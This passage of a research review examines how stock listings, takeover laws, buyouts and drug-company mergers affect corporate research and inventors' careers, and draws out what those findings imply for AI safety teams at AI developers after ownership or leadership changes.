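Inventors were about 18 percent more likely to leave a company that went public, according to Andrews (2013), who described the study for Stanford's business school. The patents of inventors who stayed fell in quality by 48 percent. Newly listed companies made up for some of this by hiring other inventors and buying companies that owned patents. Purchased patents were almost a third of their portfolios over the five years and were better than those they produced themselves. An AI developer could also buy a small safety company, but it could not buy much of what its own safety team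 knows, because that knowledge concerns the developer's unreleased models.

A possible weakness is that 95 of the 323 withdrawals came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. A crash might affect research in other ways, such as by making it harder for private companies to raise money. Bernstein compared only companies that had filed in the same year. He also found that market movements after a company had made its decision had no effect on its later research, which strongly supports the method.

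A more serious limit is that the estimate applies only to companies whose decision to list depended on the market, like the middling ones in the table. A developer whose shares are in high demand would probably list in any market, and the study gives no estimate for such companies.

Bernstein thinks the research became more conventional partly because of pressure on managers. The decline was smaller, and inventors were less likely to leave, where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from investors. But a listing also changes inventors' incentives. They own a smaller share of whatever they discover next and can sell the stock they already have, which might make them less ambitious or let them leave. Bernstein could not rule out this explanation in the draft, and it may matter a good deal at AI developers, where researchers often hold valuable stock.

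*Going Public* (2015) predicts a similar pattern for new products, with greater number and variety but fewer breakthroughs. If a safety team followed this pattern, it might publish as many papers as before while avoiding the questions least likely to yield results, and a count of its papers would not show the change.

Some technology companies have tried to raise money from the public without exposing their managers to this pressure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does Private Firm Innovation Affect Anti-Takeover Provisions in Corporate Charters?* (2018) notes that Google, Facebook and LinkedIn listed with dual-class shares, which give some owners more votes per share than others. Economists disagree about whether protecting managers in such ways helps research.

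### Laws that shielded companies from takeover

In the 1980s and 1990s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. They did so in different years, which created something like an experiment. If fear of a takeover makes managers neglect long projects, as Stein's model implies, research should have improved at the companies that gained protection.

Atanassov (2013), in *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?*, found that companies incorporated in states that passed anti-takeover laws went on to produce fewer patents than companies in other states, and that their patents received fewer citations each. Most of the decline came two or more years after a law passed, about as long as new research decisions might take to show up in patents. Atanassov concluded that the threat of a takeover keeps managers working at difficult projects and that they relax once it is gone.

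Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argued that studies of this kind had misread the legal history. Atanassov focused on business combination laws, which make a hostile buyer wait several years before merging with the target. Between 1968 and 1981, 38 states had passed earlier laws that gave companies very strong protection against takeovers, until the Supreme Court effectively struck them down in 1982. A study that starts in the 1970s and looks only at the later laws therefore counts companies as unprotected in some of the years when they were best protected.

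In a 2015 draft of their paper, Karpoff and Wittry reran Atanassov's analysis using his own data. The original estimate was a small but statistically significant fall in patents of about 1.4 percent on the scale he used. It shrank to 0.9 percent when they limited the sample to companies whose state of incorporation they could confirm, reclassified companies the laws didn't cover as unprotected, and corrected six dates. It fell to zero when they also accounted for other takeover laws and important court decisions. Business combination laws were then associated with fewer patents only at the 25 companies that had lobbied for them, and those companies may have differed from the rest all along.

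Karpoff and Wittry still found that companies produced fewer patents in states with laws endorsing poison pills. A poison pill is a plan that lets a company issue new shares to every shareholder except a hostile bidder, which shrinks the bidder's stake and makes the takeover too expensive. Atanassov's broader conclusion about takeover protection might therefore be right, even though the laws he chose were a poor test of it.

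Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, questioned the statistical method, difference-in-differences, which can give wrong results when states pass laws in different years because companies that already have protection end up in the comparison group. Suppose a law reduces a company's yearly patent output by one in its first year, two in its second, and so on. One company has had the law since 1985 and another gets it in 1989. Both companies' yearly output falls by one patent between 1988 and 1989, so the comparison shows no effect even though the law is hurting both.

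Using methods designed to avoid this problem, Baker found little evidence that takeover laws affected any of seven outcomes, including profits, investment and debt. He did not test patents. He also found that Karpoff and Wittry's corrections mattered less for those seven outcomes than they had seemed to. The corrections had made some statistically significant estimates insignificant, but the changes in the estimates were too small to be statistically significant themselves.

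Legal scholars explain such results by pointing to poison pills, which a Delaware court approved in 1985. After that, a Delaware board could adopt one in a single day, so most large companies were already protected whether or not their state had passed a further law. If the scholars are right, the laws changed very little, and finding no effect on research is almost no evidence about what fear of a takeover does. These studies would then neither confirm nor refute Stein's prediction.

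Sapra, Subramanian and Subramanian offer a way to reconcile the theories in *Corporate Governance and Innovation*. They predict that companies innovate most when takeovers are easy or when the law all but rules them out, and least in between. They report strong support in the data, but part of their evidence comes from the same disputed state laws. In a review of takeover defenses, Karpoff and Wittry conclude that these have costs and benefits that vary between companies and over the life of a single company. That would help explain why earlier studies got mixed results.

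### Buyouts and activist funds

A buyout is a more drastic change of ownership than a stock listing. An investment fund buys the whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and plans to sell it again within several years. Lerner, Sorensen and Strömberg (2011) studied patents around 472 buyouts and found no sign that long-term research suffered. Patents that companies applied for after a buyout received more citations than earlier ones, and the companies concentrated their patenting in the fields already most important to them.

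Activist funds buy a minority stake in a company and press its managers to change how they run it. Brav, Jiang, Ma and Tian (2018) found that companies reduced their research spending after an activist fund stepped in, but produced more patents and received more citations over the next five years. The gains were larger at companies whose research was spread over many fields, which fits Jensen's view that some of the earlier spending was wasteful.

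These results could also reflect a selection effect, because activist funds look for companies with obvious room for improvement, and some of that improvement might have come anyway. The wider evidence on activists is also inconsistent. Baker cites one study that found a rise in company value after activists arrived and another that found no relation.

What these companies concentrated on also matters. An owner who focused an AI developer's research on its most important fields would probably favor work that improves the models. The developer's patents and papers could then get better on average while its long-horizon safety research disappeared.

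### Instability or the new owner's aims

In these studies, research suffered most after stock listings and held up after buyouts, even though a buyout replaces the owners all at once. This suggests that what the new owners want, and how they judge managers, matters more than the disruption itself. The comparison is rough because buyout funds and the stock market deal with different kinds of companies.

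Bernstein's results also fit Stein's theory of investor pressure better than Shleifer and Summers's theory of broken promises, because research became more conventional even though no raider had removed the managers who made the promises. The results for new chief executives, however, fit the idea that commitments depend on particular people, because successors from the old management team spared more of their predecessors' weak projects. These successors may have been keeping promises or protecting old mistakes, and data on profits can't show which.

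There is little evidence that instability is a separate cause. The main findings in support are that investment falls twice as much when a chief executive is forced out, which the preceding crisis might explain, and that companies innovate least when the threat of a takeover is moderate. For AI developers, these studies suggest that a new chief executive probably means several years of reduced resources for projects the old one started, with deeper cuts after a firing. A stock listing is more likely to make research more cautious than to reduce the amount of it. The figures on safety compute that Anthropic has begun to publish could reveal cuts if it continues them, but they could miss a shift to more cautious research, since a team could keep all its chips and still give up its most ambitious questions.

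## Drug company mergers: what happened to research budgets and projects

When two drug companies merge, one set of managers takes over both research organizations and decides which laboratories and projects to keep. Economists have studied dozens of these mergers, and some have followed individual projects from one owner to the next, which researchers studying new chief executives could not do. Most found that the companies did less research after merging, but they disagree about how much of the decline the mergers caused.

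### Budgets and patents after large mergers

Ornaghi's *Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (2009) studied 27 deals among the largest drug companies between 1988 and 2004, including the one that created GlaxoSmithKline. Ornaghi and Cassi's *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (2026) summarizes that study as finding that patents fell by 10 to 20 percent and research spending by 5 to 10 percent in the three years after a deal. But a review by Haucap and Stiebale, *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (2023), gives the study's figures as more than 25 percent for patents and about 6 percent for spending.

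The summaries may differ partly because Ornaghi's estimates can be read per year or in total. In an earlier draft, *Mergers and Innovation*, he measured how far a merged company's yearly growth fell behind that of large drug companies that had not merged. Research spending grew 5.1 percentage points more slowly in the year of the merger, then 3.8, 6.0 and 7.6 points more slowly in the next three years. By the third year after the merger, a merged company was spending about 20 percent less on research than if it had kept pace with the companies that had not merged. The gap was still widening that year, later than one would expect if the only cause were the disruption of combining two companies. The patent figures vary too much from year to year to give a precise total.

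Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019), in *How mergers affect innovation*, studied 65 European mergers from 1991 to 2007, using the European Commission's merger reports to identify the markets and rivals each deal affected. Ornaghi and Cassi summarize the results as falls of 30 percent in patents and around 20 percent in research spending. In a later summary, Haucap and Stiebale give the fall in patents as more than 40 percent within four years. They also report that patents fell by 25 percent at competitors that had not merged.

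In both studies, patents fell by more than spending. Companies usually patent a compound before testing it in people, so patents mostly reflect early research, while research budgets also pay for expensive late trials. Merged companies may therefore have cut early research the most, but company totals can't confirm this because they don't show how each company divided its budget.

### Companies that merge because they are in trouble

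Large drug companies tend to merge when patents on their drugs are about to expire and they have few new drugs to replace them, as Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson found in *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries* (2004). Small companies often sell themselves because they are running out of money. Either kind of company might have cut research even without a merger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is about to lose the patent on its best-selling drug and would have to cut research spending by 20 percent whether or not it merged. It merges and cuts research spending by 25 percent, while healthy companies raise theirs by 5 percent. The merger seems to have reduced research spending by 30 percentage points when the company is compared with the healthy ones, but it reduced spending by only 5 points compared with an unmerged company that faced the same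 patent loss and cut 20 percent.

Economists make that second kind of comparison by estimating each company's chance of merging from its characteristics, called a propensity score, and comparing merged companies with unmerged ones that have similar scores. Ornaghi's draft used all the large unmerged companies as the comparison group. The published study also used a group selected by propensity score and still found that merged companies did worse. Haucap and colleagues combined this matching with difference-in-differences and examined the merging companies' rivals separately, since a merger could affect them too.

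Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson also used propensity scores, but they reached a different conclusion. Companies that looked likely to merge had slower growth in sales, staff and research spending whether or not they merged. Large companies that merged changed about as much as similar ones that did not. Ornaghi objected that their method measures changes only from a year after the merger and so misses the first round of cuts. This explains only part of the disagreement, because in his own draft more than half of the shortfall in research spending came in the second and third years after the merger, which their method covers.

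Ornaghi's other evidence is more persuasive. A year before their mergers, buyers spent 13.4 percent of sales on research and the companies they bought spent 13.9 percent, compared with 13.0 percent at other companies, so there was little sign of research trouble in advance. The shortfall in spending also remained when he accounted for each company's stock market value relative to its sales, which should reflect investors' expectations for its research. Still, matching works only on what outsiders can observe, and managers may know that a trial is going badly before investors do. Merged companies' sales also grew more slowly, which left less money for research, and Ornaghi accepts that expiring patents could explain the slower growth.

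The decline at rival companies also has two possible explanations. Rivals may have invested less because they faced less competition or had fallen behind a larger company. Or the whole field may have been running out of promising ideas, which would have led to both the mergers and the decline. In an earlier version of their paper, Haucap and Stiebale (2016) also used an instrumental variable, a substitute for random assignment like the stock market movements in Bernstein's study of listings, and found similar results. That makes the second explanation less likely, though this depends on how good the substitute was.

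### Counting the drugs in development

CenterWatch, a Boston firm that follows clinical research, studied 22 drug companies that merged between 1988 and 1999. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that three years after a merger, the combined company had on average 34 percent fewer projects in development than the separate companies had before it. The count included projects from laboratory and animal testing through Phase III, the last and largest round of trials in people.

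This figure probably overstates the damage. CenterWatch's reported analysis doesn't compare the merged companies with companies that did not merge, so it can't separate the effect of merging from the effect of an expiring patent or a run of failed trials. Some of the lost projects may have been duplicates. The mergers are also more than 25 years old, and three years is too short to see whether the companies later started new projects.

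Kenneth Getz, who ran CenterWatch at the time, later took part in a study that did include an industry benchmark. The study, described in Getz (2009), covered 24 deals of more than $1 billion each, completed between 1998 and 2004. From two years before a deal to four years after it, the number of drugs the merging companies had in development fell by 2.9 percent a year, or about 16 percent over the six years. The typical company's number grew by 6.4 percent a year, or about 45 percent over six years.

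Research spending at the merged companies rose by 14 percent a year, faster than the 10.8 percent at the typical company. This finding contradicts CenterWatch's earlier analysis and Ornaghi's results, and the comparison did not adjust for differences between the companies. But it shows that a research budget can grow while the number of projects shrinks. An AI developer could likewise report more safety compute after a merger while running fewer safety projects.

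Getz also compared how often drugs failed at each stage of testing.

| Stage | Failed at merged companies | Failed in the industry benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase I | 46.4% | 30.8% |
| Phase II | 46.6% | 58.8% |
| Phase III | 29.9% | 21.5% |

A drug entering Phase I had about a 20 percent chance of passing all three phases at a merged company and a 22 percent chance elsewhere, based on multiplying the survival rates for each phase. Merged companies differed mainly in stopping more drugs in Phase I and fewer in Phase II. If many of the drugs they stopped in Phase I would have failed in Phase II anyway, counting cancellations early would exaggerate the loss.

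### Buyers who already sold a competing drug

Company totals can't show why managers stopped a particular drug. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), followed more than 60,000 drug projects through any changes of owner. According to a working-paper version, companies had discontinued 92 percent of acquired projects by 2017, compared with 85 percent of the others. After an acquisition, a drug was 22 percent less likely to continue in development in any given year.

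The main test compares acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs with those that did not. A project overlapped if the buyer had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same disease in the same way. An acquisition's effect on the chance that the buyer would stop a project was about twice as large for overlapping projects.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows why a buyer might do this. A new drug needs another $30 million of development and has a 50 percent chance of success, in which case it would earn $100 million. An independent company expects to gain $20 million by continuing. A buyer whose existing drug would lose $60 million in sales to the new one gains only $40 million from a success, so it expects to lose $10 million by continuing and is better off stopping.

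The drug company Questcor had a monopoly with its hormone drug Acthar. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. Questcor's later owner paid $100 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission complaint.

Overlap alone doesn't prove that buyers wanted to stop a competitor. The law firm Skadden (2021) notes that a company with experience of similar drugs may recognize a bad one sooner, and that nobody knows which of the discontinued drugs would have worked. Cunningham and colleagues answer part of this objection well. They found that the effect of overlap was weaker when the patent on the buyer's own drug was close to expiring, and that it appeared mainly in markets with few competitors. A buyer has less reason to protect sales of a drug whose patent is about to expire, but the expiry shouldn't change its ability to recognize a bad drug.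 The effect was also larger when the acquired company had only one drug, so buyers were not just keeping the best of several.

"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that about 5 to 7 percent of acquisitions were made to shut down a competing drug project. The estimate is based on how much more often projects ended when they overlapped with the buyer's own. Suppose 20 of every 100 deals involve overlapping projects, and buyers continue 15 percent of those projects but 20 percent of the others. If buyers never continue projects from killer acquisitions, and continue the remaining overlapping projects at the usual 20 percent rate, then a quarter of the overlapping deals, or 5 of the 100, must be killer acquisitions.

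A study for the European Commission looked for killer acquisitions among 6,315 deals from 2014 to 2018 and found 240 with closely overlapping projects, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Commission study on Killer Acquisitions in Pharma*. In 183 of these, at least one overlapping project ended. The study identified 89 deals that may have deserved an investigation, MLex reported in *Killer acquisition concerns highlighted by EU study of pharma sector* (2024). The law firm Freshfields, in *The Dark Side of the Moon*, reads the study as giving no conclusive evidence. Even if every suspicious deal was a killer acquisition, the wish to eliminate a competing project would explain only a small part of the discontinued research.

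### Drugs that did better under a new owner

Some researchers have found the opposite pattern. In *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues (2025) found that drugs were more likely to reach the American market if another company had bought their developer. This was also true of drugs that had qualified for faster regulatory review, which the researchers treated as a sign of novelty.

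Their explanation is that small companies are good at starting projects but lack the money and experience to finish them. Phase I trials cost an average of $25 million and Phase III trials $255 million, in 2013 dollars. To test this explanation, they compared small companies bought by large ones with those bought by other small ones. As predicted, the drugs reached the market more often when the buyer was large.

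The authors work for Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy of the kind companies often hire to defend mergers. That is a reason to check the method closely but not to dismiss the result. The main difficulty is that large buyers can afford the most promising drugs, which might have succeeded under any owner. A drug also has to survive long enough for someone to buy it, so drugs that fail in their first months mostly end up in the group that nobody acquired, which can make acquired drugs look better. Cunningham and colleagues found that acquired drugs were discontinued more often, despite the same advantage. The two results are hard to reconcile, though differences in the drugs and deals studied may explain part of the gap.

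Evidence from other industries is more favorable to mergers. NERA (2023), another economic consultancy, found that mergers were associated with between $9 billion and $14 billion a year of additional research spending in research-intensive American industries. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the study. NERA tested statistically whether mergers help predict later spending, but mergers would also predict higher spending if companies merged because they already planned to expand their research. Haucap and Stiebale cite other studies that found gains across industries, and note that many of those deals joined companies in different lines of business.

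Some economists who study mergers and innovation have also changed their views. Haucap argued in *Merger Effects on Innovation* (2017) that regulators had no good grounds for presuming that mergers reduce innovation. In 2023, Haucap and Stiebale recommended presuming harm when competitors merge in a concentrated market, unless the companies can show otherwise.

### Which projects buyers cut

In *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?*, Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers (2025) followed 1,345 diabetes drug projects between 1997 and 2017, of which 144 changed owners. Only 4 percent of the projects succeeded, after an average of 14 years. Most of the acquired projects that ended were still far from reaching the market. Projects that changed owners late in development, when the risk of failure was lower, were less likely to end.

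Buyers with no diabetes research of their own were more likely to stop an early project they had acquired and less likely to build on its technology. Acquired projects did best when they closely resembled the buyer's work in both their technology and the way the drug acted. Buyers then stopped fewer projects, including their own, than one would expect without a deal, and they produced more follow-on patents.

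This complicates the finding that overlap puts projects at risk. Haucap and colleagues found that patents fell mainly in fields where both companies had been active before the merger. Ornaghi also reported worse results when the two companies' research was more alike, but his draft's test is weak because it gives every unmerged company a similarity of zero. The test would therefore show a link between similarity and damage even if every merger did the same damage.

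The size of the deals may explain some of the conflict. Malek and colleagues left out mergers between very large companies, where two laboratories are more likely to be doing the same work. The buyers that protected similar projects were not the market leaders, so they had less to lose from a new competitor. A buyer that knows the field may understand a project better but also have a reason to close it.

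Closing similar projects saves money, but it can set research back more than it seems to. If two independent approaches each have a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 36 percent. Closing one saves half the cost and lowers the chance to 20 percent. A merged company might reasonably accept that for a drug, but if the projects were developing ways to detect deception in AI models, much of the harm from failure would fall on people outside the company.

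Company politics also affect which projects survive a merger. According to Getz, merged companies first cut projects that seemed marginal, had been short of resources, or had no champion among the managers. Fierce Pharma reports that John LaMattina, a former head of research at Pfizer, has argued that repeated mergers divert scientists' energy from research to logistics and worry about layoffs.

### Competing for chips but not for customers

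Since safety research rarely threatens anyone's sales, its main rivalry with a company's products is over compute. The model that Cunningham and colleagues use for drugs can describe this. An owner continues a project when

ρπ − k > L

Here ρ is the chance of success, π is what success would be worth to the owner, k is the cost of continuing, and L is what the owner gets by stopping. In a killer acquisition, the buyer's existing drug lowers π. For safety research, L matters more, because the chips freed by stopping can go straight to a product.

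Suppose a safety program has an expected value of $30 million to the company, through reputation and help with its products, and will cost another $10 million in salaries. The chips it uses could earn $15 million elsewhere. The company continues the program because its net value, $20 million, is more than the chips would earn elsewhere. If new leaders think the chips could earn $25 million, they stop the program, even though its research is as promising as before. A safety program can therefore be at risk even if it doesn't overlap with anything the company sells.

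The drug studies also suggest that a buyer with its own safety researchers would be most likely to keep such a program, because it could probably recognize good work and use it, as the buyers with similar diabetes projects did. A small safety group might gain from joining a large developer with more money, just as a small drug company gains from a buyer that can pay for Phase III trials. If two large developers merged, though, their safety teams would be more likely to be cut as duplicates.

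A buyer with little safety research of its own is a greater concern. Like the companies that were new to diabetes, it would be judging unfinished work in a field it didn't know, but without trial phases to measure how far the work had come.

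## What happens to individual researchers after an acquisition

A merged company may file fewer patents because some of its researchers have left to do the same work elsewhere, which hurts the company but not necessarily the field. If researchers have given up research, or get less done wherever they work, the field loses too. Company patent totals can't distinguish between these cases, so some economists have followed individual inventors instead.

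### Tracing careers through patents

A patent application names its inventors and the organization that applied for it, usually their employer, so an inventor's successive applications generally show where they have worked. Ornaghi and Cassi used European patent applications to follow pharmaceutical inventors before and after 513 acquisitions that took place between 1988 and 2015.

Patent databases often replace the original applicant with the latest owner, so an acquired company's inventors appear to have always worked for the buyer. Ornaghi and Cassi restored the original applicants and worked out which companies belonged to the same group in each year. An inventor who went from Pharmacia to Novartis therefore counted as changing employers, while one who patented with Pharmacia in 1998 and with Pfizer in 2003 did not, because Pfizer had bought Pharmacia in the meantime. A comparison with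 LinkedIn profiles suggested the career histories were fairly accurate.

Inventors counted as stayers if their next patent was with the merged company and as movers if it was with another organization. The rest never filed another patent. Some had retired or changed careers, but others may have kept their jobs without producing anything patentable.

The records also show only when someone filed patents, not when they changed jobs. A researcher who patented with one company in 2001 and another in 2005 could have left before or after a 2003 acquisition, so Ornaghi and Cassi do not claim that acquisitions caused all of the additional moves they found.

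### Who left

Inventors at acquired companies were 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points more likely to stop patenting than similar inventors elsewhere. The highest estimates include anyone whose company was acquired within five years of their last patent, and the lowest use a two-year limit. The five-year limit may include people who had stopped doing research well before anyone planned the acquisition.

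Acquisitions raised inventors' chance of moving to another employer by 12.2 to 18.9 percentage points. Among inventors who patented again, 27 percent of those at acquired companies had moved, compared with 14 percent at other companies. Moves were somewhat less common when the acquired company was worth more than €5 billion.

Buyers did not manage to keep the best people. Inventors in the top fifth for recent patents were normally 18 percentage points less likely to stop patenting than their colleagues. Around an acquisition, they became slightly more likely to stop than their colleagues. Their chance of moving rose about as much as everyone else's. This is hard to reconcile with Jensen's idea that new owners trim waste, if recent patents are a fair guide to a researcher's value. However, some top inventors may have gone into management, which the data would count as stopping.

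### How much each group lost

To estimate lost output, Ornaghi and Cassi matched each inventor at an acquired company with two inventors at companies that had not been acquired. All three had filed their first patent in the same year and had the same number of patents in the previous five years, and their employers had patent collections of similar size.

Ornaghi and Cassi summarize the loss as about two patents for each inventor who stopped or moved, and nearly one for each who stayed. The figure for those who stopped covers only three years. Over five years, it rises to about three patents, while the other two losses barely change.

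| Group | Patents lost per person over three years | Patents lost per person over five years | Share of expected five-year output lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped patenting | 2.14 | 3.07 | 100% |
| Moved | 1.96 | 2.21 | 59% |
| Stayed | 0.92 | 0.97 | 23% |

The last column shows the loss as a percentage of the patents that the matched inventors filed in the same five years. Ornaghi and Cassi report lower percentages, such as 11 percent for stayers, because they divide by a total that also includes patents from the five years before the deal.

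The estimated losses for inventors who stopped patenting or moved probably overstate the effect of the acquisition. Those who stopped were matched only with inventors who went on patenting, although some would have stopped without a deal. Movers were matched with people who had not changed jobs, so their loss includes the usual setback of starting somewhere new, which can be large. Ornaghi and Cassi cite a study of laid-off workers in which losing a job that suited them well explained more than half of their later loss of pay. The estimate for stayers is more reliable, because both they and their matches kept the same employer and continued to patent.

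### A laboratory of 100 researchers

The loss per person is smallest among researchers who stay, but there are many more of them. For example, in an acquired laboratory of 100 researchers, the deal might cause 10 to stop patenting and 15 to move, both within the estimated ranges.

| Group | Researchers | Patents lost per person over five years | Total patents lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped patenting | 10 | 3.07 | 31 |
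| Moved | 15 | 2.21 | 33 |
| Stayed | 75 | 0.97 | 73 |
| All | 100 | | 137 |

Researchers who stayed account for just over half of the loss. With the highest estimates for stopping and moving, their share falls to 39 percent, still larger than either other group's. Some of the 75 would have left or stopped patenting even without the deal. If there were 20 such people and the acquisition caused no loss among them, stayers would account for slightly under half of the loss.

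The total counts a joint patent once for each inventor. If every patent had three inventors, the laboratory would lose about 46 separate patents rather than 137. This does not affect the comparison between groups as long as their teams are similar in size.

The company loses more than the field does, because the researchers who leave still do some research elsewhere. They file about 23 patents for their new employers over the five years, and their old company also loses those.

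Counting departures would therefore miss much of the damage. A safety team that kept all its members through an acquisition could still lose almost a quarter of its output if they fared like the researchers who stayed.

### Which biotechnology inventors suffered most

Verginer and Riccaboni (2025), in *The impact of biotech acquisitions on inventor productivity*, followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions between 1990 and 2010. To reduce the selection effect, they compared inventors at companies that had already been acquired with inventors at companies that would be acquired later. They found no sign that departures or output had begun to change before the acquisitions.

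In the five years after an acquisition, inventors became 13.5 percentage points more likely to have filed their last patent for the company and 6.3 points more likely to have stopped patenting entirely. Nearly half of the additional inventors who left therefore seem to have stopped patenting, rather than moved to patent elsewhere.

The number of patents fell by about 13 percent, and the number weighted by later citations fell by about 30 percent. (Reading the logarithmic estimates directly as percentages gives 13.6 and 35 percent.) The patents that inventors still filed had less influence on later work. Bernstein found a similar drop in quality after stock listings, though the number of patents held steady.

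Acquisitions hurt inventors with short records most. The estimates imply that someone who had filed a first patent two years before the deal became 17 percentage points more likely to leave, and filed about 18 percent fewer patents if they stayed. For someone with 20 years' experience, the figures were 7 points and 6 percent. Verginer and Riccaboni suggest that buyers find it harder to judge inventors with short records. AI safety is a young field, so a new owner would have this difficulty with many safety researchers.

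Among inventors who stayed after the acquisition, citation-weighted output fell by about 39 percent for those who had patented only for the acquired company and by 25 percent for those who had done nearly all their patenting elsewhere. Inventors who had worked only for the acquired company and then left became more productive than before. A safety researcher who knows one developer's internal tools resembles these inventors, but leaving might not help as much, because it ends access to the developer's unreleased models.

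Verginer and Riccaboni's estimates only partly support their other conclusion, that inventors did better if they worked in the same technical fields as the buyer. These inventors were more productive than others and less likely to leave, but this was already true before the acquisition. Afterwards, their chance of leaving rose by about 12 percentage points, almost the same as for inventors who had no field in common with the buyer. Patent filings by those who stayed fell by about 16 percent, compared with 9 percent for stayers with no overlap. Similarity to the buyer's research helped diabetes projects survive a change of owner, but it doesn't seem to have protected the inventors in this study.

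The two studies differ on whether leaving is worse than staying. Ornaghi and Cassi found that output fell more for people who left, while Verginer and Riccaboni found that it fell less for biotechnology inventors who left. This may be partly because Ornaghi and Cassi compared movers with people who had kept the same job, whereas Verginer and Riccaboni compared output before and after the deal. Both studies found that people who stayed produced less.

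### How the loss of one person affects a team

Researchers who keep their jobs may get less done because the buyer closes their laboratory or changes their projects. After buying Wellcome, for example, Glaxo closed Wellcome's main British research site, which had about 1,500 scientists and staff. Ornaghi and Cassi also suspect that departures break up the working relationships of those who remain. They call deals that damage research in this unplanned way "manslaughter acquisitions".

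People often leave when a project is already going badly, which makes it hard to measure how their departure affects colleagues. Some economists have therefore used deaths as a natural experiment, as in the research on chief executives.

*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records to compare the co-inventors of 4,714 inventors who died aged 60 or younger with the co-inventors of similar inventors who had not died. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors' citation-weighted patents were 15 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, and their earnings were 4 percent lower. Each death left an average of three surviving co-inventors, so their combined loss in citation-weighted patents by then was nearly half of what one of them would have produced.

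Most of the loss consisted of patents that the survivor and the deceased would have produced together, and the loss was larger for people who had worked together closely. Jaravel and colleagues also examined coworkers who had never shared a patent with the deceased, and showed that disruption at the company could not explain the loss. They concluded that a collaboration becomes more valuable as people learn to work together over several projects. If so, a team several years into a long safety program would have more to lose than a new one.

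The damage can also reach other institutions. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly and more than 5,000 of their coauthors. The coauthors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Only about 12 percent of the coauthors worked at the same institution as the scientist who died, and the average pair had last published together nine years earlier. The loss was largest among coauthors working on the most closely related topics, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas as well as help with the work.

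The decline became statistically significant only after three or four years, so anyone who checked on a safety team a year after its leader resigned could easily conclude that the resignation had no effect.

Some employers can prevent the drop in productivity that follows the loss of a collaborator. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) examined 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany. Overall, the inventors' collaborators became less productive, but those who worked for the same employer as the deceased did not. They were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues propose that the employer needs someone to continue the work, so the remaining collaborators can bargain for more resources and better conditions.

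This works only if the employer wants the project to continue. An AI developer with settled leaders might respond to a resignation by promoting a colleague and supplying more compute. New leaders who already doubted the program might instead use the resignation as a chance to end it.

A resignation could be more or less harmful than a death. Someone who resigns can still exchange ideas with the team, although confidentiality rules may prevent this at an AI developer. But they can also recruit others to follow, and an acquisition often removes several people at once.

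The loss of a dominant figure can help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, looked at the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Their collaborators published far fewer articles in those areas afterwards, but other scientists published 8.6 percent more, and an unusually large share of these were highly cited. Newcomers could enter the areas freely because they had their own laboratories and could apply for their own grants. At an AI developer, a newcomer with a better idea for studying unreleased models still needs the company to provide access and compute.

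### Working with the buyer's researchers

The average for stayers in Ornaghi and Cassi's study combines two very different groups. About 57 percent of stayers filed at least one patent with the buyer's researchers after the deal. They lost 0.35 patents each over three years but only 0.11 over five years, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other stayers lost 2.07 each over five years, almost as much as people who moved to a different company.

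In the laboratory of 100, about 32 people would therefore account for nearly all of the stayers' loss. One natural conclusion is that a buyer should have the two groups of researchers work together as soon as possible.

The evidence that working with the buyer's staff helps acquired researchers is weaker than it looks. Those who did so were already more productive, with 4.6 patents each in the five years before the deal, compared with 3.3 for the others. Matching corrects for that difference, but not for the way the study sorted people. An inventor who files five patents after an acquisition has more chances to share one with a new colleague than an inventor who files only one. Productive people would therefore tend to end up in the collaborating group even if collaboration did nothing for them. Ornaghi and Cassi acknowledge that researchers did not enter these collaborations at random.

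The patents also don't show whose project the two groups were working on. A researcher could drop an old line of work, join one of the buyer's projects and file as many patents as before. This reprioritization would count as almost no loss in the study. Similarly, a safety researcher who joined a product team after a merger might publish just as often even though the original long-term program had ended.

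### What these methods would miss in safety research

AI safety researchers publish their findings more often than they patent them, so a similar study would have to track them through papers. This would be less reliable, because drug scientists patent early and leave regular records of their work, while a safety researcher can spend three years on one question before publishing anything and would look the same in the data as someone who had quit.

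The publication record would also not show the loss of unpublished knowledge. For example, a lab may have only one researcher who knows that a promising method cannot detect deception, and it loses that knowledge if the researcher leaves.

A move can also change the kind of work someone does. A researcher who leaves a developer for a government institute may switch from interpretability to testing new models. They would still count as an active safety researcher but would no longer contribute to the long-term research program they left.

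The field is small enough that a study could follow individual researchers instead of relying on publication counts. It could survey each member of a team, before and after an upheaval, about what question they were working on, with whom, and whether they had the models and compute they needed. Ornaghi and Cassi suggest that merger authorities pay particular attention to companies where a few very productive inventors account for much of the output, or where research teams are tightly connected. They also recommend checking whether a buyer's plans to retain researchers are credible. For a long safety program, those plans would have to cover the projects as well as the staff, since a researcher might stay for a retention bonus after the company has canceled their project.

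## Histories of corporate laboratories that were broken up, bought or reorganized

Patent records can show that inventors produce less after an acquisition, but not which decision caused the decline. Histories of individual laboratories can help identify that decision because they give the order of events. Bell Labs, the biotechnology company Genentech, the drug company AstraZeneca and an ethics team at Twitter all went through upheaval, with very different results. These four cases can't show how often upheaval ends long-term research, since people mostly write about laboratories that did strikingly well or badly.

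### Bell Labs

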